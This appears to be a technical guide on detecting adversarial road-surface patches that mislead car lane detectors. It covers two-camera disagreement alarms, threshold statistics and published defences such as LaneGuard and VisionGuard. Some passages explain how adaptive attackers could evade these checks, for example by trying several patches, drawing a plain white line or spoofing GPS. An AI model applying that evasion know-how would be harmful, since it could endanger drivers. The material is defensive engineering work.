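| Digital perturbation in one stream | Images disagree if the change exceeds normal differences | Lanes disagree if it moves the detected lane |
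| Tampering with one computed lane | Images agree | Lanes disagree |
| Shifted bracket holding both cameras | Images agree | Lanes agree, both in the wrong place |
| Matching changes to both streams | Images agree | Lanes agree if both detectors make the same error |

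## Build a lane-disagreement alarm and test it

The output check is the only one of the two comparisons that can react to a road-surface patch, and it can do so only when the patch misleads one camera's lane detector but not the other's. The check takes little code, but it is difficult to tell a patch from ordinary detection errors within a fraction of a second. Its benefit depends on how often both detectors go wrong together.

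### From two lane estimates to an alarm

The software takes one lane estimate from each camera before any smoothing or merging. If one image is older, the software shifts its lane by the distance the car has travelled since, so that both estimates describe the same moment. It then uses each camera's calibration and height to convert both lanes to the same road coordinates, in metres ahead of the car and metres to the side.

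Next, the software subtracts one lane estimate from the other at fixed distances, for example 10, 20 and 30 m ahead. It is best to compare the middle of the lane, because the controller steers towards it. Close to the car, a door-pillar camera sees only one lane line, so the software has to compare that line and will miss a patch that moves only the other one. A patch that bends the lane shows up more clearly at 30 m than at 10 m, but calibration errors also grow with distance. A camera turned by 0.1° misplaces the lane by 1.7 cm at 10 m and 5.2 cm at 30 m, so each distance needs its own threshold.

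Suppose each camera locates the middle of the lane 20 m ahead with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.10 m, and the two errors are unrelated. Their difference has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14 m, so a threshold of three standard deviations is 0.42 m. If the errors are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the difference exceeds that threshold in 0.27% of image pairs without any attack. At 20 images a second, the check runs 72,000 times an hour and would raise about 190 false alarms an hour.

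A persistence rule ignores a difference until it has lasted for several images. Errors in successive images are seldom independent, because the images show the same worn line or shadow. If they were independent, waiting for three in a row would cut the false trips at 0.42 m to one in about 700 hours. The last column of the table instead assumes that each error lasts half a second, or ten images, before a new one replaces it.

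| Threshold | Trips per hour, one image enough | Three images in a row, independent errors | Three images in a row, half-second errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 m (two standard deviations) | 3,300 | 7 | 330 |
| 0.42 m (three) | 190 | 0.001 | 19 |
| 0.57 m (four) | 5 | Practically none | 0.5 |

A constant offset between the cameras is even worse. If one camera always places the lane 0.20 m to the right of the other, 6% of images exceed 0.42 m, and the three-image rule still produces about 15 false trips an hour even when the remaining errors are independent. Real detectors also make more large errors than a Gaussian curve predicts, so a designer should set the thresholds from long recordings of the actual camera pair. The alarm should also trip on, for example, eight excesses in the last ten images instead of requiring an unbroken run, which a single image below the threshold would reset.

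The threshold limits how far an attacker can steer the car off course when the second camera still detects the true lane. If the false lane has to stay within 0.42 m of the true one to avoid the alarm, a car that follows it ends up about 0.42 m off course. That is less than the 0.735 m that counts as a successful attack on a highway but more than the 0.285 m for a local road. Protecting the local road would take a threshold of about 0.28 m, which sets off the alarm 17 times as often.

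### Twelve images to react

The road patches of Sato and colleagues took about 0.9 seconds (18 images) on average to push the car out of its lane. The alarm has less time, because a car that is already moving sideways does not stop at once. If the patch accelerates the car sideways at a constant rate and the correction is equally strong, the correction must begin within 0.9/√2 = 0.64 seconds, or about 12 images. A rule that ignores errors lasting up to half a second uses at least ten of those images, which leaves about a tenth of a second for processing and steering. A higher threshold adds no delay, so on a highway a threshold of 0.57 m with a short wait may be the better compromise.

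Warning the driver is not enough. When Sato and colleagues injected their attack into a real Camry, the car's forward collision warning sounded in only five of the ten collisions, and automatic emergency braking never intervened. The warnings came an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, but an average driver needs 2.5 seconds to react. In their survey of 100 drivers, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the patch took effect, even with its most conspicuous version.

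The car therefore has to respond by itself, although the software cannot determine which lane is right. It could hold the last path on which the cameras agreed, slow down gently and prompt the driver to take over. On a straight road at 72 km/h, a heading error of 0.5° would carry the car 0.44 m sideways in 2.5 seconds. In a bend with a 500 m radius, a car that drove straight on would be 2.5 m off its path after the same time, so the software has to continue the last agreed curve. A gentle response also makes false alarms less harmful. Drivers might accept a chime and a slight slowdown every few hours, but hard braking that often would be dangerous.

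### The ceiling of 1 − q

Let *q* be the share of successful attacks in which the second camera's lane estimate shifts in the same direction as the first's, closely enough to stay within the alarm's threshold. The alarm cannot detect those attacks. If it reacts in time to a share *r* of the rest, it catches (1 − *q*)*r* of all successful attacks, which is at most 1 − *q*. Faster software and better thresholds raise *r*, but only a second estimate that goes wrong on different occasions lowers *q*.

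Nobody has published *q* for a road patch in front of two car cameras, but the transfer figures allow a rough estimate. Patches made for one OpenPilot lane network worked on the others 63% of the time, which suggests a ceiling of 37%. But the patches did not always work on their own network. If their success rate there was 90%, the lowest that Sato and colleagues report, between 53 and 63 of every 100 patches worked on both networks. *q* would then be between 53/90 and 63/90, and the ceiling between 30% and 41%.

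The 63% also differs slightly from *q*, because it counts cars that left their lane, not lane estimates that agreed. If both networks were wrong but placed the lane a metre apart, the alarm would catch that. It would miss a smaller error by the second network if its estimate stayed within the threshold of the first's.

The 46% from the webcam experiment by Răduţoiu and colleagues gives a ceiling of 54%. The ceiling for any two of those cameras is the same or lower, since a patch that fools all three also fools each pair. When one network processes images from two nearby car cameras, *q* is probably close to 1, as the nearly constant steering error on the model road suggests.

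None of these patches was designed with a second estimate in mind. An adaptive attacker can raise *q* by choosing among several patches. If each new patch independently has a 63% chance of misleading both networks, the chance that at least one of three does so is 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The attacker can find out which one works by testing them on the same model of car, which Sato and colleagues assume attackers can buy or rent. Optimizing a single pattern against both networks and the threshold should raise *q* further. The 37% is therefore a fair estimate only for an attacker who does not know about the second network.

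Some markings may need no optimization. As a comparison with their patch, Sato and colleagues drew one straight white line, 10 cm wide, inside the area the patch would have covered, and kept the most effective position they tried. The line pushed the car out of its lane in 2.5% of scenarios when the area was 12 m long and in 54% when it was 36 m long. They did not test how well the line transferred, but any lane detector learns to find white lines, so *q* is likely to be high.

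### A second viewpoint, a second network or a second kind of evidence

A designer with room for one more estimate has to decide where it should come from. The three options protect against different things.

| Second estimate | Against a patch made for the first camera | Other benefits | What an adaptive attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another camera, same network | Very little if the cameras are close together | Exposes dirt, glare and large misalignment | Usually nothing more |
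| Another camera, different network | A ceiling of about 37%, from patches tested between OpenPilot versions | Also exposes errors peculiar to one network | Both networks, or several patches to choose from |
| A different kind of evidence, such as a map | Can contradict both cameras at once | Also exposes errors the cameras share | A false position, or a false lane that stays under the threshold |

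A different network on the same camera would have about the same upper limit on catching patches as one on a second camera, but it would fail whenever that camera did. The second camera is mainly useful for exposing faults. Evidence that does not come from a lane detector has no fixed limit from patches transferring between detectors, but it has errors of its own. Three published defences show how large those errors can be. One examines the pixels under the detected line, one consults a road map, and one monitors how the car moves.

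### A small network that judges each detected line

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) describes a defense that leaves the lane detector unchanged and adds a small network to check its output. The software fits a curve to each detected line, cuts out the strip of image along the curve and straightens it into a 128-by-40-pixel image. The network then classifies the strip as a real or fake lane line. Xu, Ju and Wagner trained it on labelled lines from a public set of road images and on fakes that begin on a real line and veer off. The defense needs only one camera and adds about 10% to the computing time.

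The detector caught 96% of faint digital perturbations and 98% of patches scaled to lie on the road, at a setting meant to reject 5% of real lines. A car relies on two lines, so a 5% error rate at 20 images a second means 7,200 false rejections an hour. Lowering that rate lets more attacks through. The next table gives the results against adaptive attacks, which also tried to fool the small network.

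| Real lines rejected | Digital perturbations missed | Fixed-size patches missed | Road-scaled patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 21.0% | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 49.6% | 7.1% | 9.9% |

Even a 1% rejection rate leaves 1,440 false rejections an hour, so the check would still need a persistence rule. The adaptive attack was also fairly weak. It first misled the lane detector and then altered the strip to get past the small network, because the cutting and straightening step blocks backpropagation. An attack that optimized for both at once might do better.

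The patch results are weak evidence of how the test would handle a Dirty Road Patch. Xu and colleagues pasted squares of up to 100 by 100 pixels, at most about 0.9 m across on the road, into still images. The squares changed the detected lane only nearby, so the researchers gave the small network the attacker's intended line instead of the detected one. Much of that line probably ran over plain asphalt, which is easy to reject. A Dirty Road Patch covers many metres of the lane, so its pattern would fill the strip. A white line or a row of stickers might pass the test because it looks like a lane line.

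### Comparing the detected lane with a public map

LaneGuard, from *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (Sato, Wang and colleagues, 2024), compares the detected lane with the shape of the road on Google Maps or OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. Detailed lane maps cost too much to cover most roads, and an ordinary satellite receiver is accurate only to about 5 m. LaneGuard therefore ignores where the car is within the road. It shifts the map route sideways until it passes through the car, turns it to match the car's direction of travel, and measures the area between the route and the middle of the detected lane over the next 20 m.

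The test used the same 80 scenarios as the Dirty Road Patch study. The area averaged about 30 m² in normal driving, equivalent to a 1.5 m gap along the whole 20 m, and about 140 m² under attack, equivalent to a 7 m gap. With a threshold near 90 m², LaneGuard caught 89% of the attacks with either map. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those scenarios, so the result is somewhat better than it would be on new ones.

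The 7 m gap also helps an output check. A patch that wasn't designed to evade the check moves the lane so far that a threshold of half a metre, or even a metre, should expose it, provided the second camera still finds the true lane.

On 11,558 stretches of normal driving, LaneGuard gave a false alarm in 12% of images, or about 8,600 an hour. The researchers had left out slow driving and any stretch where the human driver strayed more than a metre from the path the lane detector suggested, so ordinary traffic would probably produce more false alarms. In one of the false alarms they examined, the software had matched the car to the wrong point on the map and expected a bend about 100 m too early. In another, the car was pointing slightly away from the direction of the road.

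They then tried taking the average, median, minimum or maximum over several images, but none improved the results overall. Position and heading errors last much longer than a twentieth of a second, so neighbouring images share them. Errors lasting half a second cause the same problem for a persistence rule.

A road trial with a dashcam produced no false alarms, and the alarm missed a simulated attack in only four individual images. But the car covered 2 km at about 120 km/h, which takes one minute, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 180 an hour at 95% confidence.

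Sato and colleagues did not test LaneGuard against an adaptive attack. They expect an attack that stays below the threshold to be slow enough for the driver to step in, but it may not be. If a patch makes a straight lane appear to curve gently, so that its middle is 1 m to the side at 20 m ahead, the area between that curve and the map route is about 7 m², less than a quarter of the normal average. At 72 km/h, a car following the curve would be 1 m off course after one second, with a sideways acceleration of only 2 m/s². Whether a patch can produce such a mild curve for long enough is untested. Comparing two cameras with a 0.42 m threshold would work better than the map against a false lane this gentle, if the patch did not also fool the second camera.

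The map check also depends on the car's position, which attackers can falsify. Shen, Luo and colleagues reverse the comparison in their system LD3, which uses the detected lane to expose a false GPS position. On recorded drives, LD3 caught every attack without a false alarm. Each method relies on the source the other checks, so an attacker who could mislead both the lane detector and the GPS receiver might defeat either method.

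### Watching the car's own motion

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for attacks in the car's motion, without examining any images. It is based on the idea that a printed pattern seldom works in every image as a car approaches, so the perception software's output keeps changing and the car brakes or accelerates unevenly. VisionGuard combines satellite positions with motion-sensor readings to estimate the car's position, speed and heading, and predicts the same quantities from their recent history. If the estimate differs too much from both a short-range and a long-range prediction, it issues a warning. It then adds up the differences over a set number of steps, 50 in most of the tests, and reports an attack if the total passes a second threshold.

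In simulation, VisionGuard caught every attack, all of which targeted the recognition of stop signs and obstacles. In a comparison with two other defences, VisionGuard took an average of 5.0 seconds to catch one attack and 6.5 seconds to catch another. Outdoors, a small vehicle driving at 18 km/h towards altered stop signs raised the alarm in all 30 runs, at the 40th image, about 1.3 seconds in. All of these times are longer than the 0.9 seconds a Dirty Road Patch needs.

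An unaltered sign triggered a false alarm in 3.3% of the outdoor runs when it stood on the right and in none when it stood on the left. Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms. In simulated runs at 45 and 90 km/h, the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 10%, depending on the length of the warning period. When Han and colleagues varied the thresholds, the totals for normal and attacked runs overlapped, and the attacked run scored higher in about 86 to 93% of comparisons, depending on the attack.

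In discussing adaptive attacks, they vary the thresholds but do not include a patch designed to pass the check. They argue that no pattern can work throughout an approach, and support this with a proof that the chance of fooling every image shrinks exponentially with the number of images. The proof multiplies the chances for single images as if they were independent. At 95% per image, a patch would fool all of 18 independent images only about 40% of the time. But neighbouring images of the same patch are very similar, and a road patch does not have to fool them all. The Dirty Road Patches succeeded in nearly every scenario. Han and colleagues did not test lane detection, where a patch that bends the lane smoothly might make the car move much as it would in an ordinary curve, which VisionGuard should not flag.

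| Defence | Attacks caught | False alarms | Test against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (Xu and colleagues) | 96–98% | About 5% of real lines | Two-stage attack on still images |
| LaneGuard (2024) | 89% | 12% of images | None |
| VisionGuard (Han and colleagues) | All runs, on signs and obstacles | 0–10% of normal runs | Thresholds varied, no new patches |

We cannot rank the three defences by their percentages, because the attacks differ and the percentages count different things. None of the three is enough for lane centering on its own. When two cameras disagree, the small network and LaneGuard could help the software choose between them, which it would otherwise have no basis for doing.

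### Testing the alarm

A useful test measures every step from the marking on the road to the position of the car. The cheapest place to start is a simulator that renders every camera and lets the car steer. *Securing the Lane*, for example, compares defences for lane detectors in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The final runs should use the production cameras on a closed track. Sato and colleagues could not do this because they had no private test site and OpenPilot would not engage below 45 km/h on their car. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also calls for more realistic tests, because controlled experiments differ from the unpredictable conditions of real driving.

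The test needs harmless markings as controls, because an alarm that sounds for every repaired crack has not detected an attack. It also needs a plain patch of the same size and colour as the attack patch, to show whether the pattern or the patch itself sets off the alarm. Sato and colleagues used such a plain patch in their driver survey. Testers should also do each run once with the alarm off, so that they don't credit the alarm when the patch would have failed anyway.

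| What lies on the road | What the alarm should do | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual, over many hours | Stay silent | False alarms per hour |
| Seams, tar strips, worn lines, a plain patch | Stay silent | Reaction to harmless markings |
| A patch made for one camera | Sound in time | Protection against an attacker who does not know the check |
| A patch made for all the cameras and their networks | Sound in time | The ceiling 1 − *q* in practice |
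| A patch that also aims to stay under the threshold | Sound, or keep the car in its lane | Protection against an adaptive attacker |
| An ordinary road, with one lens covered or one camera turned | Sound, or report a fault | Protection against faults |

For each run, the tester should record the lane detected from each camera, the time between the first wrong lane and the alarm, and the car's largest sideways deviation. If the car crosses the line, the alarm has failed, even if it sounded in every run. The tester must set the thresholds before the test begins. Anyone who adjusts them afterwards to suit the results, as LaneGuard's developers effectively did, needs to test again on new patches and roads.

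An alarm that catches every attack in a small test may still miss some in use. If it misses 5% of attacks, it has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 independent trials without a miss (0.95⁶⁰), so zero misses in 60 trials leaves a miss rate of nearly 5% possible at the usual 95% confidence. One miss in 60 raises that limit to 7.7%, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a miss. These figures assume that the trials are independent. Sixty passes over one patch mostly test the alarm against that patch, so the trials should vary the pattern, road, light and speed. Likewise, after 300 hours of normal driving without a false alarm, the true rate could still be one per 100 hours.

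An assessor can find most weaknesses in a supplier's report by asking how the attacks reached the cameras. If the testers only altered pixels, as in the evaluation of AD², the report contains no evidence about markings on the road. Pasting patches into only one camera's images guarantees a disagreement that a real marking would not cause. A test that uses a single viewpoint or still images leaves out the vehicle's approach to the marking, so it can't show whether the alarm reacts in time.

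A high detection rate with no false-alarm rate for normal driving is also a warning sign, because an alarm that always sounds would catch every attack. Another is a false-alarm rate given only per image, since false alarms on 1% of images mean 720 an hour. If the attackers in the test did not know about the check, the result applies only to attackers who don't know how it works.
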